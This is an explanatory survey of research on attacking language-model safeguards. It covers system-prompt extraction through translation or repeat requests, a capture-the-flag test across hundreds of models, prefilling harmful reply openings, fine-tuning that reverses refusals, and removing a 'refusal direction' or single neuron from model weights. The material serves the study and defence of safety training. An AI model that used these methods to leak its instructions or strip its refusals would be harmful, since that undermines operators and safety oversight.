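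Perez and Ribeiro made an early study of the problem in 2022, using 35 applications built on OpenAI models, according to *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024). They told the model to disregard its instructions and print either a phrase they chose or the instructions it had been given. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives an 11-word example of a prompt that asks for the instructions. The model, text-davinci-002, received the developer's instructions and the user's words as one continuous text.

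Zhang and colleagues wrote five requests by hand, ranging from six words to about 24. Some asked for everything said so far, while others added a fake refusal or the opening of a compliant reply. These five extracted most of the hidden prompts in a development set. For the main test, the researchers used GPT-4 to write 100 paraphrases, sent all 105 requests to most models, and kept the reply that a second model rated most likely to be accurate. On average across three collections of prompts, they approximately recovered between 67.9% of prompts (Alpaca-7B) and 95.2% (Llama-2-70B-Chat). They recovered 86.0% from GPT-4, using only 15 queries. Exact matches were less common, at 42.5% to 74.1%.

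None of the planted prompts asked for secrecy, so those figures measure how readily models repeat instructions they haven't been told to hide. The researchers then tested live products that had protections. Bing Chat's instructions told it not to discuss them, and asking for them in English failed. Asking for a Japanese version worked, probably because a filter was checking the output for the English text.

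Large surveys of public apps also found high rates of leaks. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), handwritten prompts exposed those instructions in most of the ones tested. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues ran an automated set of prepared prompts on 14,904 custom GPTs drawn at random from a list of 349,000. They report that 92.2% could be made to reveal their instructions, though the paper elsewhere gives 92.9%. Yang and colleagues tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Alibaba's and Baidu's equivalents, and found that between 81.0% and 93.5% of the apps leaked their instructions.

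About 52% of the leaking apps in Yang's study had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. This figure doesn't show whether such instructions help, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts of the apps that didn't leak and check whether secrecy instructions were more common there.

The wording of a request can greatly affect whether a model reveals its hidden instructions. In *RepeatLeakage*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted 90 system prompts from real custom GPTs in three open models. They compared their 20-word request, which asks for everything the model has received in its original format, with the handwritten queries from the two earlier studies. The table gives the share of prompts recovered almost word for word, meaning with a similarity score of at least 99%.

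| Model | Peng's 20-word request | Perez and Ribeiro's queries | Zhang's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 77.8% | 30.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.2% | 34.4% | 2.2% |

Zhang's queries did far worse here than in the original study, probably partly because Peng and colleagues measured the chance of success in a single attempt, whereas Zhang's method picked the best of many replies. Peng and colleagues suggest that models also misunderstood requests to repeat the "conversation". Their own request also tells the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, which gives it another advantage. They did not test the request without that phrase, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from clearer wording.

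Queries found by automated search may copy hidden prompts more accurately than plain queries do. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested two search methods on four open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. PLeak optimizes its queries on models that the attacker controls, and LeakAgent trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Without defences, PLeak recovered 73% to 95% of prompts exactly and LeakAgent 84% to 95%. On the same public collection of role-play prompts, Zhang's plain queries had recovered 14% to 85% exactly, depending on the model, and 77% to 98% approximately. However, the two studies used different models and slightly different definitions of an exact match, and neither compared plain and optimized queries directly.

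Queries found by search have a clearer advantage in getting past filters. PromptGuard 2, a Meta classifier for detecting attacks in users' messages, caught at least 94.5% of Zhang's queries in every test by Nayan and colleagues, but only about 35% of LeakAgent's.

### One secret code in 363 models

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) describe the broadest test of current models, a capture-the-flag game called Nevan. They gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, including translations, poems and games. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code. Only an exact copy counted. Each character could be any of 62 letters and digits, which allows about 4.8 × 10^28 codes, so a model could not have guessed the right one.

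The catalogue listed 363 models, but 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for a text test. The agent got the code from 296 of the remaining 346 (86%).

The first technique asked the model, in a single message, to translate its instructions into French. It worked on 116 models, about a third of those the agent could test, even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation. A single request to rewrite the instructions in simpler English, keeping the code unchanged, worked on 67 more. Counting four models released after the catalogue was fixed, at least 272 of the 300 successful conversations needed only one message from the user. One model revealed the code after a request buried in a very long text, and another after five messages that built up from small agreements.

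These counts don't show which techniques are most effective, because the agent stopped testing a model once it had revealed the code. The agent therefore tried each later technique only on the models that had resisted the earlier ones. French looks much more effective than other languages mainly because the agent tried it first.

The results do show a difference between older and newer models. The table lists some of the models from four developers.

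| Developer | Gave up the code | Did not give up the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.8, Sonnet 4 to 5, Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, both gpt-oss models | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash |
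| xAI | Grok 4.20, 4.3 and 4.5 | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 |

GPT-5 did not reveal the code but three of its successors did, so age alone doesn't explain which models reveal it. All the DeepSeek and Mistral models in the catalogue revealed it, including recent ones.

The agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the remaining models, and obtained one more code. It tried forged system messages, invented languages, requests for visible reasoning, and tiny edits such as swapping capital and small letters. Neither the elaborate attacks nor the tiny edits achieved much on these models, where plain requests had failed. Serpa and colleagues caution that this shows only that their attempts failed, and that a model might treat a real password differently from a meaningless code.

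A refusal can also reveal information. The researchers asked three models to repeat lists of three-character strings. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which never revealed the full code, repeated all 20 lists of random strings but refused 8 of 20 lists that included three characters from the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 such lists, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated them all. An attacker could in principle use the first two models' refusals to test guesses about the code a few characters at a time.

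### Why so little is needed

One explanation is that the hidden instructions are already in the model's input. The model only has to copy them to leak them, and it copies text constantly when it quotes, edits or summarizes, whereas it has to compose the content of an answer to a harmful request.

Peng and colleagues tried to test this by comparing two tasks. In one, the model completed a factual sentence, such as one on the capital of France, and in the other it repeated the sentence. They added random noise to the embedding of a noun and measured the probability of the correct next token. For Llama-3 on one set of facts, the noise cut this probability from 0.92 to 0.40 in the factual task but only from 0.75 to 0.69 in the repetition task. Restoring the noun's original internal vector at a later layer raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.63 in the factual task but only from 0.69 to 0.72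 in the repetition task. They concluded that repetition relies on the context and not on knowledge stored in the weights.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored only the first token of the repeated sentence and added noise only to the words after it. A model can copy the first word of a sentence without reading the noun, so the noise had little chance of interfering. The Nevan codes are better evidence of copying, because a random string that appears exactly in the output must have come from the prompt.

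Still, the ability to copy explains only why a leak is possible and why the leaked text is accurate. The 50 models that kept the code secret also had it in their context, and there is no reason to think GPT-6 Astra is worse at copying than GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, leaked slightly more, but a correlation of 0.28 across 11 models could easily be due to chance.

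A second explanation is that a request to repeat or translate some text looks harmless, so it doesn't trigger the refusals that models learn for requests about weapons or burglary. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing how harmful the same request appears. The PromptGuard result complicates this explanation a little, because it shows that a trained classifier can easily recognise plain extraction requests. If chat models treat these requests as harmless, it is probably because their training didn't teach them otherwise.

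A third explanation is that secrecy depends on an instruction in the prompt, while refusal of harmful requests comes from extensive training. To keep the secret, the model must put the developer's instruction above the user's, although it receives both as tokens in one sequence. Wallace and colleagues (2024), cited by Serpa and colleagues, found that models often give the two equal priority and that training them on conflicting instructions makes them more robust. But a formal ranking of roles isn't enough, since both gpt-oss models revealed the code despite the ranking in their template.

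Nayan and colleagues found that putting protective instructions before and after the user's message helped some models much more than others. Against PLeak, this defence cut exact recovery of the hidden instructions from 73% to 28% on GPT-2 and from 92% to 52% on Llama 3.2, but only from 95% to 90% on Qwen2.5.

Yang and colleagues looked inside models for the reason and found that, early in a leaking reply, attention moves from the secrecy instruction towards the attacker's request, which they call attention drift. They attribute this to the model's attention scores, which tend to be higher for the request, and to softmax, which magnifies the difference. A score that is higher by 2 gives a weight e², or about 7.4, times as large. They also built a defence that pulls attention back to the instruction, and it prevented leaks about as well as the best existing methods. This supports their account,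 though the defence could work partly for other reasons.

The third explanation best fits the differences between models, since developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions. But none of these experiments compared a secrecy instruction with trained refusal in the same model, and the developers of the models that resisted Nevan may also have changed many other things.

### The repeated word that released training data

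Serpa and colleagues recount another very short request that exposed hidden text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped and began to output passages memorized from its training data, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI then blocked the method.

A system prompt is part of the model's current input, so an app's operator can protect a password by leaving it out. The operator can't remove memorized training data, which is stored in the model's weights. An attacker extracting training data also has less control than one extracting a prompt, because the request doesn't specify which passages will appear.

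In a prompt leak, the model copies the text as the user asked, whereas in the repeated-word leak, private text appears only after the model fails to keep copying. The ease of copying from context therefore can't explain the repeated-word leak, which has more in common with the one-space attack on Vicuna, where an unusual input also seems to have returned the model to behaviour it learned in pretraining.

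## Why the first words of the reply decide the outcome

The added space that defeated Vicuna worked only at the point where the model's reply begins. The shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues describe would explain why the position matters. If safety training has little influence beyond the first few tokens, an attacker only has to get past the opening words.

### Five words that made a base model refuse

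Some of Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of their 330 harmful instructions when it wrote the whole reply. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. The longer opening lowered the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Google's chat version of the model had a rate of 2.1% when it wrote the whole reply.

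In ordinary writing, people who apologise and say that they can't do something rarely go on to do it. Both models had evidently learned this pattern in pretraining. A developer can therefore get a model to refuse by making the first words of an apology more likely, because the model will then complete the refusal.

This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that real safety training takes it. To find out, the researchers compared the chat and base versions of the same model token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k of a reply, it is

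D_k = Σ_i p_aligned(i) × log( p_aligned(i) / p_base(i) ),

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. The two probabilities are those that the chat version and the base version give to token i after reading the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the reply. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree exactly. It is large when the chat version strongly favours tokens that the base version considered unlikely.

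Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the chat version gave the first one a probability of 98% and the base version gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 2.2. If the figures were 60% and 55%, it would be about 0.005.

Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the divergence along them. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. At the start, only the chat version favours a refusal. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the two versions make similar predictions.

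Part of that decline might appear with any two versions of a model, because text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and good models then tend to make similar predictions. A more direct test is to start the chat model's reply with harmful text and see whether it recovers.

### Prefilling a harmful opening

A model normally draws its first token from p(y_1 | x), where x is the request inside its template. With prefilling, somebody else fixes the first k tokens of the reply, and the model draws the next one from

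p(y_{k+1} | x, y_1, …, y_k).

The model receives tokens supplied at the start of its reply in the same form as tokens it has generated. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the chat versions of Llama and Gemma with the first tokens of harmful answers, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. The models had learned not to start such answers, but they often continued one that had already begun.

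Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 open models from six developers on 179 plainly harmful requests. They tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, and also sent each request 115 times with no opening supplied so that both conditions had the same number of tries. They counted a reply as harmful only if two separate judge models agreed that it was.

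Without any prefilling, one recent version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. Other models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, refused far more reliably, and prefilling made a much larger difference to them. With all 23 kinds of opening available, the researchers succeeded on nearly every request against almost all of the recent large models. They succeeded on 75% of the requests against Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

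However, a few agreeable words were not enough for most of these models. Across six recent large models, opening the reply with a generic statement of willingness to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, even with five tries. Openings that also named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening on 73.7%. How far the first words go into the forbidden subject therefore seems to matter more than their agreeable tone.

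### Undoing the training in six steps

If safety training mainly changes the opening tokens, it should also be easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test requests that produced harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

So few updates can hardly have taught the model much about weapons or fraud, which means it must have had the relevant knowledge already. During the retraining, the loss on each correct token was −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss was highest on the first few tokens, because a chat model gives a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer. The gradients, which determine how strongly each token changes the weights, were also largest there. The retrained model differed most from the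 original at the start of its replies.

The result also explains some other weaknesses. Attackers who search for an adversarial suffix usually try to make one agreeable opening more likely, and Qi and colleagues argue that this works because the model's resistance lies in the opening. They give a similar explanation for attacks that sample a reply repeatedly under different settings. One of the samples may happen to start without the usual refusal, and the model then continues from that opening.

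### Measuring the refusal gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, reduced the choice at the start of a reply to a single number, the refusal gap:

gap = highest refusal-token logit − highest compliance-token logit,

with both logits taken at the first position of the reply. They compiled the two lists of tokens from the first words of models' responses to harmful and harmless queries. The softmax formula turns the gap directly into odds. Dividing one token's probability by the other's cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula and leaves

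p(refusal token) / p(compliance token) = exp(gap).

The researchers measured the gap for 520 harmful requests in the base and chat versions of three small models, using the same chat template for both versions. The gap was wider in the chat version for 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. The table gives the median gaps and the average effect of adding one token after the request. The researchers' search method picked the "well-chosen" token from a shortlist of tokens that were plausible under the model, and the "random" token came from the same shortlist.

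| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, chat | Effect of one well-chosen token | Effect of one random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | Narrows by 4.8 | Widens by 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | Narrows by 2.1 | Narrows by 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | Narrows by 2.5 | Widens by 1.4 |

The base versions of Llama and Gemma already had a slight tendency to refuse, which fits the earlier finding that a base version of Olmo refused more than half of a set of unsafe prompts. Later training made that tendency much stronger.

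For a typical harmful request, the chat version of Qwen has a gap of 1.5, which means odds of exp(1.5), or only about 4.5 to 1, in favour of the refusal token. Llama's gap is 12.7, which means odds of about 330,000 to 1. Adding one well-chosen token of average effect moves Qwen's gap from 1.5 to −3.3, so the compliance token becomes the favourite at about 27 to 1. The same kind of addition moves Llama's gap from 12.7 to 10.6, and refusal remains the favourite at about 40,000 to 1.

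The example combines medians with averages, so it describes a typical case. Half of the requests had a wider gap than the median, and many tokens have less effect than the average. The last column also shows that a disturbance doesn't always weaken a refusal, since on two of the three models, a random plausible token made refusal more likely on average.

This arithmetic suggests one reason tiny inputs sometimes succeed, which is that a small change is enough when the gap between the two logits is small. A role-play prompt may contain hundreds of tokens, but only their net effect on the two logits matters here, and some of them may widen the gap. Sampling temperature also matters, because the odds at temperature T are exp(gap / T). Doubling the temperature reduces Llama's odds from 330,000 to 1 to about 570 to 1.

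The gap is a good summary only if refusals start at the first token, and they nearly always did. The most likely first token was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of the unmodified requests, depending on the model, and most of the exceptions were refusals with a longer preamble.

However, the measure compares only two tokens and ignores all others, including tokens that begin neither a refusal nor a compliant answer, such as the space that defeated Vicuna's safeguards. The space took up the first position and moved the choice between refusing and complying to the second, which the measure doesn't cover. Li and Liu also report that suffixes that close more of the gap succeed more often, but they describe this as a check of internal consistency because they had selected the suffixes for closing the gap.

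The three models are also very small. When the researchers added a single agreeable word after each request, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave harmful, relevant answers to 58.5% of requests, and the 72-billion-parameter version to 3.7%. Among the Llama models, the rate rose with size, from 22.9% at one billion parameters to 42.5% at 70 billion. A wide margin in a small model therefore may not hold in larger models of the same family.

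### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals that people wrote, and people don't naturally write a reply that starts to explain how to make a weapon and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for continuing one instead of refusing.

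DPO is harder to explain this way, since it trains on pairs that include a harmful reply as the one to avoid. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a cause that would apply there too. They call it autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. A model's wish-list of plausible next words is long at the start of a reply and short in the middle of a stock phrase. In formal terms, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which

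p_base(next token | text so far) > 1 − ε.

If p is the probability the model gives the correct token, a training loss of −log p has a gradient of size 1 − p on that token's logit. When the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the gradient is 0.98. When it gives the twentieth word a probability of 99%, because the refusal is already well under way, the gradient is only 0.01. Training therefore changes the model's prediction of the first word far more than its prediction of the twentieth.

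Lyu and colleagues prove this as a theorem. They use a matrix A, which contains the derivatives of each token's probability with respect to each logit. If the next token is nearly certain, the sum of A's squared entries is below 2ε, so changes to the weights barely alter the late predictions. Each update therefore leaves the late tokens about as predictable as before, so the next update also has little effect on them, and this continues throughout training. The same argument applies to the harmful replies in DPO, whose later tokens are also easy to predict once the reply has begun.

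The proof depends on ε being small, but the measurements don't show that it is. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. That probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the theorem bounds the squared size of A below 1, which is true of any set of probabilities. The push at such a token would be 0.5, weaker than at an unlikely first word but far from zero.

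An average of 0.5 may still come from a mixture of very different tokens. Some tokens in the middle of a sentence are nearly certain, such as the end of a half-finished word, while others could be any of several synonyms. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended language and say the result supports a softer version of their assumption. That seems fair, because gradients probably do weaken later in a reply, but the theorem applies to an idealised model that is much more certain than these two models.

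The theorem also assumes a learning rate small enough that the weights can move only a limited total distance over the whole run. Any sufficiently short run would leave the late tokens almost unchanged, so some of the conclusion comes from this limit and not from consistency.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models tend to be consistent and continue whatever they have begun, a harmful passage should be able to redirect a reply at any point, not only at its start. Shallow alignment alone wouldn't lead us to expect this. To test it, Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random position, added the first tokens of a harmful answer, and let the model continue.

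It worked more than 75% of the time on both chat models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Passages as short as ten tokens could make a model comply, even after a long refusal. The researchers also further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and compared the two positions directly.

| Length of harmful passage | Success inside a refusal | Success at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
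| 25 tokens | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 100 tokens | 85.8% | 84.3% |

The position made almost no difference. A model that had already written a refusal was as easy to redirect as one that had written nothing.

This makes "depth" a questionable description. Depth is a distance from the start of the reply, and it suggests a protected zone that could be made longer. In this experiment, the model had passed through that whole zone safely and still failed. The outcome depended on the text immediately before the next token. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training should teach models to break off from harmful text wherever it appears. They point to a copy of the model trained to recover from harmful openings. With 25-token passages, it failed only 3.8% of the time when they came at the start, but 18.4% of the time when they came inside a refusal.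 Still, 18.4% is far below 76.6%, so most of the training's effect carried over to other positions.

These models followed the most recent passage rather than the general direction of the reply, so "consistency" isn't a perfect description either. After a hundred tokens of refusal and ten tokens of harmful instructions, a model that kept to the general direction would go back to refusing. Recent models also often abandoned the generic agreeable openings in the FAR.AI tests, which points to another limit. The tendency to continue seems to be strongest when the latest text is specific and already contains forbidden material.

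Depth remains a useful idea for attacks through the user's message. An ordinary user can't insert text into the middle of a reply, so such an attack has to take effect at the opening. Someone who controls the reply itself may find the start convenient, but can also attack at many other points.

### Models that reason before they answer

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found few cases in which reasoning models corrected a bad start, although such models might be expected to decide late and be able to recover. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

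A simple classifier was trained to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's internal vector at the first reasoning token. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier told them apart between 84% and 95% of the time. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, presumably because these models begin their reasoning in much the same way whether or not they later refuse. The internal vectors predicted refusal only weakly through most of the user's request, but much better near the end of the input, before the model had written anything.

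The model might still change course after its answer becomes predictable. To test this, the researchers generated eight lines of reasoning for each request, cut each one off after a fifth of its length, and sampled eight final answers from that point. If q is the share of refusals among the answers, 4q(1 − q) measures how mixed they are. With eight answers per cut, coin flips would give an average of 0.875. The actual averages were below 0.2, about what we would expect if roughly 95% of the answers from each cut agreed. The later reasoning rarely changed the outcome, even though the model often appeared to be weighing the request. About 74% of its apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

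When Ri and colleagues switched on reasoning, the usual decision changed for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. But no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and gpt-oss refused both kinds more often.

These results show that the models commit early, partly before the first word. They don't show that the first few words decide the outcome, since a fifth of a long chain of reasoning may be hundreds of tokens. In these models, the opening of the text is better seen as a sign of the decision than as its cause. The prefilling results are consistent with this, as they show that supplied text can override the decision, whatever the model was about to write.

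When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the models typically wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then often refused in the visible answer. The marker that ends the reasoning seems to return the model to a position where it has learned to refuse, much as Vicuna refused from the exact position where its replies normally began. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

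The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss complied with only 25% of requests when the researchers placed all 23 kinds of opening in its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why the request broke the rules and then refused. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning and supplied the start of the final answer, both versions complied with at least 99% of requests. Much of the model's resistance therefore seems to depend on its reasoning before it answers. However, an opening placed in the reasoning and tailored to the model's usual way of reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

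Training can also move the point of decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before committing to an answer. The KL divergence between the safety-trained and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *ShallowDefend* argues that this removes the single weak point at the start of the reply, but the peak suggests that some of the weakness may have moved to the decision token. The result still shows that safety training doesn't have to concentrate on the first tokens. It has done so in most chat models because they decide there.

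### Who can still write the opening

Prefilling used to be an ordinary feature for developers. Anthropic's older documentation recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a format or keeping a character consistent in role-play, though not for models in extended thinking mode. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards now return an error if a request supplies the start of the final reply, while earlier models still accept it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that this change can affect developers moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026.

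Anthropic says that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, although it lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the former uses. Whatever the motive, the change removes the most direct way to control how Claude's replies begin.

Other companies still offer the feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a test option that forces a reply to begin with text the developer supplies, and another that lets the developer supply the reasoning as well. Huawei Cloud, which hosts open models for other businesses, documented a similar option in August 2026. When a model is open, withdrawing the feature from a hosted service would protect only that service.

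## Where refusal is located inside the network

Ri and colleagues could predict a refusal from a model's internal vectors before the model had written a word. Other researchers have edited those vectors to find out which parts of the network a refusal depends on. There is good evidence that small edits can stop refusals. Tiny attacks may work in a similar way, with the right token disturbing one small place where refusal sits, but there is much less evidence for this.

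### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At the template tokens that follow the request, they recorded the model's running vector, the residual stream. For each layer and each of these positions they calculated

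r = (average vector on harmful requests) − (average vector on harmless requests).

The vector r points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each layer and position gives a different r, so the researchers compared them all on a separate set of requests. They looked for one that caused refusals when added and stopped them when removed, and whose removal barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests.

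To remove the direction, they divided r by its length, which gives r̂, and replaced every vector x in the residual stream with

x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂.

The number r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along r̂. If x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), that distance is 3 and x′ is (0, 4). The part of x at right angles to r̂ doesn't change. The researchers removed the part along r̂ at every layer and position. To add the direction, they added r to the vectors at a single layer.

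The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer of these requests and give unsafe answers. When the direction was added, they refused harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by applying the same projection to every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

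W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀW.

This has exactly the same effect as editing the vectors while the model runs. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. The models mostly kept their general abilities. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points across all 13 models.

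A model that stops refusing doesn't always give harmful answers. When asked how to make a bomb, an edited Gemma 7B described something like a bath bomb, with baking soda and optional essential oils.

The system prompt also made a large difference to how often the attack succeeded in one model family. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt.

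| Edited model | Success without system prompt | Success with default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant. The difference in wording doesn't explain why the models behaved differently, because Llama-2's prompt barely affected the edited Qwen models. Llama-2 can apparently act on a written safety instruction without the refusal direction, so the direction probably doesn't contain all of the model's safety behaviour.

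Arditi and colleagues call their finding an existence proof. They say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might have no simple meaning.

### One neuron in seven models

The refusal direction runs through every layer, so unlike a component, it has no single location in the network. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Neuron i has an activity h_i, a single number, and a fixed output vector w_i, and adds h_i w_i to the residual stream.

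Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, researchers at Apple, showed in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (May 2026) that changing one such neuron can stop a model from refusing. They tested five Qwen3 models and two Llama-3.1 models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with Qwen3's reasoning switched off. They searched for neurons whose activity differed between harmful and harmless requests and strongly affected the odds of a refusal. They then held each of the five best candidates at various fixed values while the model answered 191 harmful requests, and tested the most effective combination of neuron and value on 100 new requests.

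The experiment is causal because it changed only the neuron's activity and kept the requests and weights the same. A Claude model counted a reply as a success if it was coherent and didn't refuse. The success rate ranged from 77% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 98% on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over all seven models for both this judge and a second one, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

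| Edit | Success, Claude judge | Success, Llama Guard 3 | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron held at a fixed value | 91.7% | 91.9% | −8.8 points |
| One neuron, adjusted to each prompt | 90.4% | 90.1% | −0.6 points |
| Refusal direction removed at every layer | 93.1% | 91.6% | −0.3 points |

Setting the neuron to a fixed value was a crude edit that lowered Llama-3.1-70B's MMLU score by 18.2 points. In a gentler version, the researchers first measured how strongly the neuron responded to the prompt. They changed its activation by a large amount only if the response was strong, so most harmless prompts were hardly affected.

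Kazemi and colleagues describe the edit as suppressing the neuron, but it does more than silence it. Holding the neuron at a value m changes the layer's output by

(m − h_i) w_i.

In all seven models, the most effective m was several times as large as the neuron's usual activity on harmful requests and had the opposite sign. The edit therefore pushes the residual stream along w_i much further than the neuron normally would, at every position. Llama-3.1-70B needed the largest push relative to its neuron's usual activity, which may be why it lost the most accuracy.

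The neurons are active at the template tokens just after a harmful request, and in some models also on the harmful words themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron was active for a question about how to murder someone but inactive for one about a murder of crows. The researchers measured activity at the template tokens when they chose the neurons, so the neurons' activity there is less surprising than it seems.

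The same neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions of four Qwen3 models. Three of the neurons were active on harmful words in the request, and the fourth, in Qwen3-14B, was active at the start of the model's continuation. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that safety training changed when this existing signal appears and connected it to refusal. This agrees with the slight tendency to refuse that Li and Liu measured in base versions of Llama and Gemma.

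A neuron that responds to harmful requests can also be used to detect them. The researchers compared seven such neurons with Llama Guard 3 on 450 prompts, 250 of which were harmless but worded to look suspicious. Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's neuron ranked them correctly 96.9% of the time, and Llama Guard 97.5%. Both classified 90.2% of the prompts correctly, although the researchers had chosen the neuron's threshold to suit this set. The other six neurons did less well, ranking pairs correctly between 85.3% and 90.6% of the time.

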